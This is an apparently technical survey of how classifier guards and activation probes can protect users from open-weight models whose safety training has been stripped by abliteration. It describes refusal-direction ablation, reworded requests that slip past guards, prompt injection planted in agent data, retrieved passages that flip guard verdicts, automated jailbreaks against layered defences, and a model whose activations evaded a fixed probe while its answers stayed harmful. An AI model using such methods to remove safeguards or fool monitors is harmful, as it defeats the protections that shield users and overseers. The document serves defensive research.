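- p_t and the score just before it are both at least 0.70.

Suppose the scores run 0.20, 0.75, 0.40, 0.72, 0.81. The lone 0.75 has no effect, and the guard stops the answer at the fifth token. The first condition lets the guard stop a harmful one-token answer, which a rule requiring a long run of high scores would miss. The second catches an answer that gradually becomes harmful without any one token standing out.

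To train such a guard, Lenin and colleagues needed to know where the harm begins in each unsafe answer, which they call the onset. They labelled the tokens before the onset safe and the rest unsafe. If an answer opens with a refusal and then gives a procedure, the onset is where the procedure starts.

In their first training set, only 3,122 of the 144,721 unsafe answers (2.2%) contained any safe text before the harm. The rest were harmful from the first word, so the guard could predict most labels from the request alone, and training did little to make it follow the answer. The resulting guard still scored respectably, with an average F1 of 72.8% on six public benchmarks and 91.6% on HarmBench.

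Lenin and colleagues exposed the weakness with 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request and were similar, but one turned harmful midway and the other stayed safe. The guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, neither in 40.4%, and never only the safe one. On the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. They conclude that the guard was judging the request rather than the answer.

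That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the guard did not ignore the answers entirely. Half of the HarmBench answers are safe responses to harmful requests, and the same guard flagged none of these while catching 84.5% of the unsafe ones. The paired answers share a request, a topic and much of their vocabulary, so the guard had probably learned to recognise refusals but not to tell a careful answer on a dangerous subject from one that someone could use to cause harm.

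Further training on such pairs raised the average F1 to 83.6%, but mid-answer harm remains difficult to detect. In an earlier round, the version with the better F1 had an onset recall, which measures mid-answer detection, of 47.6%. Another version reached 72.6%, but its F1 was about five points lower. The guard also lets through the tokens between the onset of harm and the stop, so Lenin and colleagues advise operators who can tolerate no leakage to delay the display slightly. For answers longer than its limit of 2,048 tokens, the guard scores one window at the start and one at the end, so harm in the middle of a 5,000-token answer could go unscored.

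Removing safety training has two opposing effects on late-starting harm. Lenin and colleagues took many of their harmful answers from models with reduced safety tuning, which tend to start helping at once, and harm in the first sentence is the easiest kind to stop. But Young found disclaimers in about 21% of the answers he checked from abliterated models, and a warning followed by instructions counts as late-starting harm. The difference between 2.2% and 21% may come from the choice of models or from Young's broad definition of a disclaimer. On Orr's blunt requests, a model without safety training would give about 2 late-starting harmful answers per 100 requests at the lower rate and about 20 at the higher, compared with only about 6 harmful answers of any kind from the aligned models.

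Innocent requests sometimes lead to harmful answers. In an example from Lenin and colleagues, the answer to a question about pesticide toxicity drifts, after several paragraphs, into explaining how to make the poison. An input classifier should pass that question, so only the generator itself or the output classifier can prevent the harm. It is unknown how often models without safety training drift this way compared with aligned ones.

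### Conversations, documents and languages

A user can also spread a harmful project over many turns, each harmless when read alone. HaloGuard 2.0 scores one request and one answer, and Lenin and colleagues leave scoring whole conversations to future work. The generator usually receives the full conversation, so an aligned model may detect the harmful project and refuse. If recognising harm and refusing are separate functions, as Orr argues, a stripped model may also detect it but still continue. Stripping would then increase the risk from slow escalation, but this is an inference from tests with single requests.

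Extra context can also mislead a guard. In the retrieval study by She and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University, Oracle and other organisations, adding the harmless Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful requests made the five guards reverse 10.9% of their verdicts on average when they classified inputs. Of these reversals, 72% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 had the highest reversal rate, at 24%. When the guards classified outputs, they reversed 8.4% of their verdicts on average.

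A single passage caused most of the effect, and adding up to ten changed little more. Passages drawn at random also caused reversals, so the relevance of the text is not the main cause. The passages also reversed about 14% of verdicts on 1,569 harmless requests, but most of those reversals corrected a false alarm. She and colleagues therefore infer that encyclopaedic text pushes guards towards "safe" whatever the request. Increasing one guard's reasoning effort lowered its reversal rate by only about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on answers.

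An operator can avoid this effect by giving the guard the user's words without the documents. But the guard then cannot detect instructions an attacker has hidden in a document, and it may misclassify an answer such as "yes, follow step three but double the amount", which is harmful only when read with the document.

Removing a model's safety training does not change an input classifier's verdicts, but the model then answers more of the requests that the classifier wrongly passes. She and colleagues cite earlier work in which retrieved documents made aligned models give unsafe answers more often, so the increase from removing safety training may be smaller with retrieval.

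Language affects the guard and the generator in similar ways. On Meta's internal tests, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful English answers but only 43% on average in seven other languages. Its false positive rate also fell, from 11% to 3%, so lowering its threshold might reduce the difference. Changing the threshold cannot fix the weakness in Lenin and colleagues' multilingual guard, because both of its error rates were higher in Hindi than in English. It missed 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi and 4.6% in English, with false positive rates of 12.8% and 4.7%.

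Abliteration in English also removes refusals in other languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that removing a refusal direction found in any one of three languages raised compliance to around 90% or more in every language where the model had refused reliably. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the test to languages with little training data, using Qwen2.5 14B. The original model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance to 99% in Belarusian and nearly 100% in the other languages.

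Stripping therefore makes the model much more compliant in languages like Belarusian, where it had still refused about three quarters of the requests, but changes little in Tajik, where it had hardly refused any. The figures for Bashkir and Tajik are rough because Ivanova used WildGuard to judge compliance, and WildGuard's F1 on harmful answers drops from 81.4% on English benchmarks to 63.5% on a test in 17 languages. Operators need a guard that works in those two languages even if the model's safety training is intact.

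### Tool calls

Some services let the model act as an agent that calls tools to send emails, move money or run commands. The harm then comes from what the tool does, and the text of the call may look ordinary. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that erases a computer's files. Llama Guard's verdict depends on the surrounding text, but the important fact is that nobody can undo the command. Llama Guard 4's category for code interpreter abuse covers some attacks, such as taking control of the machine that runs the code, but not a payment to the wrong account.

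Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, measured this gap on TS-Bench, a set of labelled agent actions introduced in *ToolSafe* (2026). The table shows F1 in percent on its two parts. The Harm part comes from tasks where the user asks for something malicious. The Dojo part comes from tasks where the user's request is innocent but an attacker has planted instructions in the data the agent reads.

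| Model | Harm | Dojo |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 77.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 82.3 | 26.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (general model) | 76.4 | 90.3 |
| StepGuard 4B | 75.2 | 93.0 |

An F1 of zero means that Qwen3Guard caught none of the unsafe actions in the Dojo part. Its accuracy there still works out at about 71%, because most of the actions were safe and it let nearly everything pass. Both ordinary guards did well when the user's request revealed the harm and badly when it did not. Zheng and colleagues trained their own model, StepGuard, to check each proposed action before the agent carries it out, so such checks are possible. The operator would have to add this third kind of guard to the usual two.

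Aligned models also refuse harmful tasks less often when using tools than in conversation, so removing their safety training changes their behavior less. In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024) tested the model on 28 harmful tasks, such as using email and cryptocurrency to bribe an official. The aligned model refused all 28 when asked for advice on them in a chat, but completed 18 when given tools. After abliteration it completed 26. The test is small, and for some tasks the only evidence of success was the model's own report.

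The more recent *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where the hazard appeared only on the screen. The open-weight and flagship models carried out the harmful action in 70.9% to 91.6% of tasks without step-by-step reasoning and in 17.5% to 51.9% with it. When the researchers added one sentence about the hazard to the user's instruction, the general models carried out the harmful action in 1.1% to 22.0% of tasks. Five proprietary setups did so in at most 3.6% of tasks even without that sentence, though for three of them this was partly because they also failed to act on harmless tasks.

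Removing safety training should therefore matter most when the user states the harm openly, which is also when the input classifier is most likely to catch it. When the harm appears only in a file or on a screen, many aligned agents already go ahead, and text classifiers give little protection whether or not the model has been stripped. If an agent does stop at such hazards, stripping it would remove the only safeguard. An operator also cannot judge how safely an agent will act from the text it writes. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3 produced less unsafe text than GPT-5.2 (9.4% against 17.0%) but made more unsafe tool calls (16.8% against 8.0%).

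### What a block does not supply

Refusal training has changed since the first open chat models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among three kinds of reply. The model answers harmless requests in full, gives general guidance without operational detail on restricted subjects, and declines with a reason and an alternative when no part of the request is safe.

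During reinforcement learning, each reply earned a reward equal to the product of two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A dangerous reply earns nothing, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little because it doesn't help the user. A reply that leaves out the dangerous part and offers something useful earns the most. The helpfulness score counts indirect help, such as clearly explaining the refusal or suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal.

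Yuan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about the current and wiring needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's older model o3, which was trained to refuse, answered a neutrally worded version in full but refused a blunter one asking for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the figures, directed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

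They compared the two kinds of training on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and by 10 points on malicious ones. GPT-5 and o3 also differ in many ways besides safety training, so a second comparison, between two models that differed only in safety training, gives stronger evidence. The model with the new training was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. On malicious prompts, its safe replies scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 4.

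The new training also made failures milder. Of the answers to biological questions that the grader judged unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. All these tests are OpenAI's own. In a separate comparison, however, outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also preferred the new replies.

When a guard blocks an answer, it replaces it with a stock message. A hard refusal scores 1, the lowest mark, on the helpfulness scale that Yuan and colleagues used. According to NVIDIA's page, screening answers instead of requests has the advantage of letting the model answer an unsafe request safely. Most of that advantage disappears with a stripped model. In Orr's test, only 2% of the five originally aligned models' answers were refusals or partial answers after abliteration. His requests were blunt, which leaves little room for a partial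 answer, so the loss on dual-use questions is less certain. When a guard misses one of a stripped model's answers, the user is also more likely to receive full instructions than the softened version that safe-completion training encourages.

An operator can reply that none of this has to come from the generator. Lenin and colleagues let the service decide what follows a flag, and one of their options is to replace the rest of the answer with a safe one. Llama Guard returns the harm category, so the service could show a helpline number after a self-harm flag and a different message after a flag for drug crimes. A scripted message has advantages in a crisis, since a clinician can approve it beforehand and its wording never varies.

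However, a script appears only after a classifier flags something. Llama Guard 4's definition of self-harm covers answers that "enable, encourage, or endorse" it. If a user mentions losing the will to live while asking for help with a cover letter, and the generator simply writes the letter, the answer does not meet that definition. An input classifier might flag the message, but the system would then withhold the letter too. Scripts are an even worse substitute for partial answers. With only one fixed message for each of 14 categories, a nurse who asks about overdoses would not learn which part of the question is safe to answer.

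The operator could instead send flagged requests to a second, aligned model to answer. That would restore partial answers and explanations for the requests that a guard catches, but it would require running another generator and would not change the replies to requests that the guards pass. The operator could also train or steer the stripped model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way of adjusting a model's activations so that its refusals become explanatory and constructive, but the method preserves the model's existing refusals, and a stripped model has few to improve.

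Whether stripping affects flattery is unknown, because Orr, Young, and Dombrowski and colleagues all measured refusal or compliance. Abliteration targets a direction tied to harmful content, so it may not change how readily a model contradicts its users. Uncensored fine-tuning is more likely to change this, because the maker chooses which answers to keep in the training data. A filter like Hartford's, which removed more than refusals, could remove examples of a model disagreeing with a user. Neither a guard nor a script would make up for that loss, because Llama Guard 4's list covers agreeing with someone's bad plan only if the plan itself is a listed hazard.

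## Fitting the guard to the generator

An operator can adapt a guard to a stripped generator by resetting the guard's threshold, retraining it on a better mix of texts or switching off any parts that cause a known error. An operator who runs the generator can also use an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the generator's internal states instead of its text. Most of the evidence on these repairs comes from tests with aligned models, though some of the evidence on activation probes comes from abliterated ones.

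### Resetting the threshold

Resetting the threshold requires no training. The operator collects the stripped model's answers to harmless requests from the service's own traffic, runs the guard over them and picks the threshold at which the guard flags an acceptable share, say 1%. The operator then measures the guard's recall at that threshold on labelled harmful answers from the same model. This should be repeated for every new generator, since even two abliterated versions of one model can differ widely in what they answer.

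The sample of harmless answers has to be large. With 10,000 answers, a measured false positive rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. With 500 answers the standard error is 0.44 points, so the true rate could easily be between 0.1% and 1.9%.

The sample also has to be harmless, which is hard to guarantee on an uncensored service. Suppose 3% of the answers in it are harmful and the guard gives those its highest scores. A threshold that flags 1% of the sample will then miss two thirds of the harmful answers. Someone has to check at least the highest-scoring answers by hand.

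Lenin and colleagues raised the average F1 of HaloGuard 2.0 by about three points by choosing a separate threshold for each of their six benchmarks. They rejected this as unrealistic because nobody knows in advance which kind of text a deployed guard will receive. An operator with one generator and one kind of customer knows more about that text, but three points is probably an optimistic estimate of the gain, because Lenin and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same answers they used for scoring.

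Changing the threshold cannot help if the guard scores harmful texts no higher than harmless ones. In Karne's test of input classifiers, WildGuard scored a random indirect harmful request above a random harmless message 96% of the time, while Llama Guard 3 did so only 70% of the time. As a result, allowing 10% false positives removed most of WildGuard's leaks but few of Llama Guard 3's.

### Temperature scaling

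Guards are often too confident in their verdicts, as Liu and colleagues found. Temperature scaling corrects this with a single number. If p is the guard's probability that a text is unsafe, its log-odds are

s = log(p / (1 − p))

Temperature scaling divides s by a positive number T and converts the result back into a probability:

p_T = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/T))

The operator chooses the T that gives the correct labels the highest probability on a labelled set of the stripped model's answers. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5. With T = 2, for example, 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.95 becomes 0.81.

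Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number, which leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. A probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so no verdict changes at that threshold. At any other threshold, the operator could get the same verdicts by moving the threshold instead, so temperature scaling catches no harmful answers that a threshold reset would miss.

Calibration gives the operator a probability they can use to make decisions. Suppose that letting a harmful answer through is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The operator should then block every answer whose probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the guard reports 1% for answers that are harmful 20% of the time, this rule lets through answers that should be blocked.

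Temperature scaling does not correct a base-rate shift, because it treats scores above and below 50% alike. That correction requires adding a constant b to the log-odds:

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s/T + b)))

The 16-fold rise in the odds of harm worked out earlier gives a b of log 16, or about 2.8. An operator can fit T and b together, but the labelled answers must contain harm in the same proportion as the real traffic. A sample made up mostly of benchmark requests would make b far too high.

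### Training on answers from models that comply

If the guard ranks the stripped model's answers badly, it needs new training data, and the obvious first source is models that don't refuse. WildGuard's developers used Dolphin models for this. Lenin and colleagues used models with reduced safety tuning, and added aligned models to supply refusals and hedged answers.

Other developers have changed different parts of the data. Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million samples, 58.8% of them answers, but Feng and colleagues list the make-up of its training data as undisclosed. For the Nemotron guards, the notable addition was 5,200 safe answers in Aegis 2.0, written by Google's Gemma 2 27B.

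Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic text generated from a written constitution of restricted and permitted content, according to Lenin and colleagues. The output classifier scores each token of an answer, and Anthropic has not released the classifier's weights. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) reports that the successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, showed that probes on a model's activations can match external classifiers with a fortieth of the computation. Both systems protect Anthropic's own models, so an operator of an open-weight model whose safety training has been removed could copy the method but not the classifiers.

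Training on answers from unaligned generators does not guarantee a good guard. Lenin and colleagues compared average F1 on six benchmarks of harmful answers, taking some of the scores from other developers' reports. Qwen3Guard 8B scored 83.6%, WildGuard 81.4%, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron guard 80.2% and Llama Guard 3 70.5%. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0, trained on all those compliant answers, scored only 72.8%. It wrongly flagged 23.0% of the harmless answers and missed 30.2% of the harmful ones. The guards differ in policy and size, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the training answers. But the first version's weak result shows that the training data also needs suitable harmless answers alongside the harmful ones.

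### Rewriting requests on both sides of the label

Karne's experiment on input classifiers shows how much the harmless training data matters. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 harmful requests and kept the other 197 for testing. Each version of the training data was used in three runs with different random seeds. After each run, Karne reset the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary WildChat messages, then measured false positives on other harmless text.

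The harmful rewrites in the table are the indirect, direct and blunt wordings of each request. Karne made harmless rewrites the same way from 450 WildChat messages. The hard negatives are 1,350 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, taken from OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusals. The recall column covers the 105 indirect test requests that the aligned Gemma had answered, and the next three columns give the share of harmless requests flagged. All figures are percentages.

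| Added training data | Recall | Ordinary | Indirect | With harm words | Recall on 24 unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 23.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 44.2 |
| Harmful requests as written | 42.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 46.1 |
| Harmful requests as written, hard negatives | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 33.4 |
| Harmful rewrites | 97.8 | 0.7 | 16.1 | 11.2 | 64.0 |
| Harmful and harmless rewrites | 88.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 55.3 |
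| Harmful and harmless rewrites, hard negatives | 91.4 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 44.1 |
| Harmful and harmless rewrites, harm-word rewrites, distillation | 87.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 52.4 |

Training the guard on harmful rewrites alone raised recall from 24% to 98%, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless requests that were worded indirectly. In its training data, indirect wording appeared only in texts labelled unsafe, so it learned to treat the wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless rewrites cut that rate to 1.1%, and recall was still 89%.

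Training on ordinary hard negatives caused the opposite error. The OR-Bench requests are indirect and close to harmful subjects, but all are labelled safe. When Karne added them to the harmful requests as originally written, recall fell to 3.5%, far below the original guard's. When the training data also included the rewrites, recall on the test requests held up, but the guard lost all its gains on the unseen benchmarks. Its recall on persuasively worded requests fell from 36.1% to 3.5%.

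The remaining problem is false positives on harmless requests that contain a violent word, such as a question about killing a Python process. The guard trained on both kinds of rewrites flagged 9.4% of these, against 0.4% for the original guard. Karne halved this rate by adding harmless rewrites that contain such words and a distillation term, which penalizes the guard when its score for a harmless text moves away from the original guard's, but recall on persuasively worded requests fell by 13 points.

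Blocking harmless requests is a bigger problem on an uncensored service, where requests about fiction and security work often contain violent words. If 2,000 of 10,000 harmless requests contained such words, then at these rates the original guard would block about 120 of the 10,000, the guard trained on both kinds of rewrites about 250, and the version with the distillation term about 170.

For a stripped model, the most important measure is recall on all indirect requests, which Karne does not report for the retrained guards. That recall is probably at least 89%, since guards generally caught refused requests more easily than answered ones. If so, at most 11 of every 100 indirect requests would get through, compared with about 60 with the original Qwen3Guard. Karne's results also held for Llama Guard 3, but Karne tested only single messages in English.

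### Pairs of answers to the same request

Lenin and colleagues applied the same principle to an output classifier. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 relied more on the request than on the answer, so they wrote a second training set of 106,043 answers, 52,761 safe and 53,282 unsafe. Every safe answer has an unsafe counterpart that responds to the same request in similar words and at similar length, and differs only in giving harmful help. Such answers are called counterfactual because they show how the label would change if only the harmful part changed. About half of the unsafe answers begin with a caveat or a refusal and turn harmful later.

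Two failed attempts by Lenin and colleagues explain the design. In one, they relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points, apparently because the guard began to treat whole subjects as safe. In the other, the safe and unsafe answers in each pair came from different generators. The guard then judged 88% of held-out pairs correctly, up from 13.9%, but its average F1 on the benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. They attribute part of the gap between these two gains to the guard learning to tell the generators apart by style.

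This supports the worry that a guard may learn to associate an unaligned model's style with harm. An operator should therefore not train the guard on harmful answers from the stripped model and harmless ones from an aligned model. The stripped model can write both, since it will usually comply when asked to explain a dangerous subject without usable detail. None of these studies tested this approach on an abliterated generator.

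The second training set lowered the false positive rate across the six benchmarks from 23.0% to 14.3% and the share of harmful answers the guard missed from 30.2% to 19.5%. On Aegis 2.0, the guard missed far fewer harmful answers, but its false positive rate stayed at about 27%. On WildGuard's test set, which probably includes answers from uncensored Dolphin models, the false positive rate fell from 14.1% to 4.9%, but the guard missed 30.1% of harmful answers, slightly more than before.

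Some of the overall gain is probably also specific to these benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues built the new answers around mistakes the guard had made on the same six benchmarks, though they kept the benchmark texts out of the training data. They reviewed 3,107 mistakes by an intermediate version and traced 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to policy differences. An operator who turns every disagreement with a benchmark into training data would teach the guard some of those wrong labels.

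Training on the new answers alone made the guard worse overall, with an average F1 of 69.1% in an earlier round. This happened because its scores became so compressed that no single threshold separated the classes well. The released guard averages the weights of the first version and the retrained one, which restored the scale of the scores.

### Switching off the refusal shortcut

Feng and colleagues offer a way to correct one error, the tendency of guards to treat a refusal phrase as a sign that an answer is harmless. They left the guard's weights unchanged and attached an on-off gate to each of its components (attention heads and neurons). They then searched for a small group of components that reproduced the error, using 300 cases in which an inserted refusal had changed a correct verdict. Another 150 examples, half refusals and half compliant answers, served as a reference for the guard's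 normal behaviour. Finally, they permanently switched off the components responsible for the error, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total, depending on the guard.

Across seven guards, the average share of harmful answers missed because of refusal cues fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. For WildGuard, the worst affected, it fell from 37.7% to 2.9%. The repair also worked when the cue came at the end of the answer, although the researchers had searched only with cues at the start.

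The paper presents ordinary performance as largely preserved because average F1 fell by only 0.3 points. However, the average false positive rate, calculated from F1 and recall, rose from about 3.7% to 5.8% as recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7%. Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flagged 37 of 1,406 harmless answers before the repair and 90 afterwards, while Qwen3Guard 8B hardly changed, going from 69 to 72. Part of the benefit for Llama Guard 3 probably comes from a general shift towards "unsafe", which a lower threshold would also give.

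The masking repair needs no answers from the stripped model. It is most useful to an operator who already runs WildGuard and finds that the generator's disclaimers often sound like refusals. It would help little with Qwen3Guard 8B, which missed only 6% of harmful answers because of such cues.

### Does a signal of harm survive abliteration?

An activation probe can work on a stripped model only if the model still represents harm internally. Mishra and colleagues distinguish two signals that a probe might read, one that the request is harmful and one that the model will refuse it. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues had earlier found the harm signal at the last token of the user's request and the refusal signal at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins. Mishra and colleagues retested this finding.

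The simplest probe multiplies the activations h by a list of weights w and adds a constant:

score = w · h + c

Abliteration prevents any layer from writing along the refusal direction r̂. If nothing else changed, a probe with weights w, fitted before the edit, would lose (w · r̂)(r̂ · h) from its score on an activation h. The loss would range from zero for a probe at right angles to r̂ to nearly the whole score for one that points mostly along it. In practice the other components of h change a little too, so the operator should refit the probe on the stripped model.

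Three studies of abliterated models suggest that the models' activations still carry information about harm that a guard could use. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models, some of them abliterated, and 100 labelled examples of each kind were enough to find it. The direction depends on how the activations are collected. Reading the last token and taking the maximum over all tokens gave nearly perpendicular directions, and removing one left the other almost intact. The models seem to represent harm in more than one direction, so an edit that targets a single direction is unlikely to erase them all.

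*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) tested a detector of harmful prompts on base, aligned and abliterated versions of two very small Qwen models. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was within 0.005 for the abliterated and aligned versions. It also separated harmful prompts from harmless but aggressive-sounding ones perfectly in all six models, which is suspiciously good. Mishra and colleagues found that every activation monitor they tested was almost perfect on familiar kinds of prompt and much worse on reworded ones.

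*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) abliterated Llama 3 8B with Heretic and fitted a linear probe to the model's activations on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset. On held-out answers from the same dataset, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC of 0.89.

An AUROC of 0.89 can mean low recall for an operator who tolerates few false positives. If the scores of harmful and harmless answers both follow bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to a recall of about 28% at a 1% false positive rate and 49% at 4%. The curves may well have other shapes, so the operator has to measure recall at the threshold in use. The probe's AUROC was also measured on answers written by other models, and its performance on the abliterated model's own answers could be better or worse.

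### What probes on aligned models suggest

Tests on aligned models cast doubt on how much a probe adds to a text classifier. Mishra and colleagues ran 38 activation readers, as well as Llama Guard 3, on their reworded prompts and 15 aligned models. They matched the false positive rate to each model's refusals in the same way, typically at 4.5%. The models refused 32% of the harmful prompts. Latent Guard, a detector that compares activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts, caught 44% when it read activations at the end of the template but only 23% at the end of the request.

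The better result came from reading the model's plan to refuse. Mishra and colleagues showed this with prompts that one model refused and another answered, by checking whether each model's Latent Guard score followed that model's own decision. A score of 0 means no such link, and a model's own probability of opening with a refusal scores about 0.45. Latent Guard scored 0.23 at the end of the template and 0.04 at the end of the request. Every reader that clearly outperformed the models' refusals followed the models' decisions in this way.

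An operator should therefore expect a probe at the end of the template to lose much of its advantage after abliteration, because the edit removes the signal the probe uses. This is an inference, since none of the 15 models had its safety training removed. The signal at the end of the request should survive better, but it is less useful. A linear probe there, trained on 2,000 examples of each kind, caught 31% of the harmful prompts. A classifier trained on the text alone of the same examples caught 33%, and Llama Guard 3 caught 40%. The probe clearly beat the text classifier only on harmful requests wrapped in a persuasive argument.

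Mishra and colleagues conclude that such probes work no better than the model's own refusals. That is discouraging for an aligned model, which already has the refusals, but more encouraging for a stripped one. A probe that catches 31% where the aligned model refused 32% would restore roughly what abliteration removed, at the same false positive rate. That rate depends heavily on the harmless prompts used to set the threshold. When Mishra and colleagues set it on harmless prompts that merely sounded alarming, the linear probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models had refused only 4% of them.

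Karne tested two probes and a version of Latent Guard on the aligned Gemma 4 31B, at a 1% false positive rate. These detectors flagged 43% to 45% of the indirect requests and 87% to 99% of the blunt ones. If abliteration did not change their readings, about 360 of the 647 indirect requests would get past them to the abliterated generator, compared with about 298 that would get past WildGuard.

Speed is the main argument for probes. The probe that Khatri and colleagues built for an aligned Llama 3.1 8B has 12.6 million parameters and runs in under a millisecond, because it reuses activations that the generator computes anyway. Its F1 on Aegis 2.0 was 83.5%, against 77.3% for Llama Guard 3, but the comparison favors the probe because it was trained on other examples from the same dataset. An operator who cannot run a second large model on every request could use a probe as the first check and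 send only doubtful cases to a text guard. The probe would need a low threshold for flagging requests, since the text guard would not check any that the probe passes.

### Training the stripped model against a probe

The operator can also train the generator to lower the probe's signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* did this with the abliterated Llama 3. At each step, the model wrote answers, the probe scored the activations, and training pushed the activations towards the harmless side. A second loss term penalised changes to the model's answers to ordinary instructions.

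The result depended on whether the researchers kept updating the probe. With a fixed probe, the activations crossed to the harmless side while the answers stayed harmful, with a harmfulness score above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they refitted the probe after each step, the answers became much less harmful, and the model kept at least 95% of its general ability. After the training, a newly fitted probe still separated harmful from harmless answers about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90. An operator who fits a probe once and then continues to fine-tune the generator risks the same mismatch between activations and answers that occurred with the fixed probe.

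Abliterating the retrained models again changed their harmfulness scores by between −0.03 and +0.07, whereas abliterating the ordinary Llama 3 raised its score from 0.09 to 0.76. The retrained models hardly ever refuse, so there is little refusal to remove. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one of them gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". The models answered other harmful requests with broken text or without usable instructions.

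*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* does not report how often the retrained models also evade harmless requests by misreading them. An operator who chose a stripped model to avoid needless refusals would need that number, because misreading a novelist's question about poison as a question about cooking would be as unhelpful as refusing it. A text guard would not flag the problem, since a fajita recipe is safe.

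## Tests of complete setups

A full comparison would send the same requests to an aligned model and to a copy with its safety training removed, testing each with no guard, with an input classifier, with an output classifier and with both. Alotaibi and Ahmed come close to this with two models that differ in how readily they refuse, the weakly aligned Vicuna 7B and the strongly aligned Llama 2 7B Chat, but neither has had its safety training removed.

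One test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, to compare each model alone, behind an 8-billion-parameter guard that checks both the request and the answer, and behind a stack of seven safeguards, including that guard. The other six are two filters for odd-looking text, two activation probes, a system prompt that urges the model to refuse, and a step that sends altered copies of the request to the model and takes a majority vote on the answers.

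### One guard around a weak model and a strong one

Alotaibi and Ahmed made three attempts at each request, using an automated attack that took account of the safeguards in place. The table gives the share of the 300 attempts that produced a harmful answer.

| Setup | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 15% |
| Guard only | 3% | 1% |
| The six other safeguards | 57% | 6% |
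| All seven | 2% | 0% |

Vicuna behind the guard gave harmful answers 3% of the time, compared with 15% for Llama 2 with no protection. Under this attack, the guard more than made up for Vicuna's weaker safety training, while the six other safeguards together did much less. The zero in the last row does not prove safety. Even 300 independent attempts with no harmful answers would be consistent with a true rate of about 1%, and these were three runs on the same 100 requests rather than 300 independent attempts.

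A second automated attack, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first, gave a different result for the guard. It got harmful answers from the unprotected Vicuna 22% of the time and from Vicuna behind the guard 19% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of attempts failed against the guard, but 78% failed without it. The comparison is slightly unfair to the guard, because the attacks on protected setups continued from the results of the attack on the unprotected model. Alotaibi and Ahmed also review earlier work in which determined attackers got through complete layered setups.

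Alotaibi and Ahmed's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a stripped model would leak behind the guard. The guard blocked 98 of the 100 requests sent as written, whichever model stood behind it, because those verdicts depended only on the request. A stripped model that answered everything would therefore leak at most 2 of the 100, fewer than the 7 that Vicuna leaked with no guard. The guard also blocked 96% of the prompts that the first attack produced, so a stripped model would leak at most 4 of those. However, an attacker facing a stripped model would only need to get past the guard, and might find better prompts.

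The estimate for plain requests probably overstates how well the guard would work in ordinary use. JailbreakBench requests state their aim openly, and in Karne's test, guards caught such requests far more often than indirect ones.

### Correlation between the layers

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked each safeguard separately on Vicuna and measured how strongly the safeguards' failures on the same harmful requests correlated. For the 15 pairs that did not include the guard, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations may not reflect shared blind spots, because they are about as high as the correlation between the successes of two runs of the same attack on Vicuna with no safeguard, which averaged 0.62.

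Most of the agreement seems to arise because some requests are easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.17. On Llama 2 it fell only from 0.29 to 0.19.

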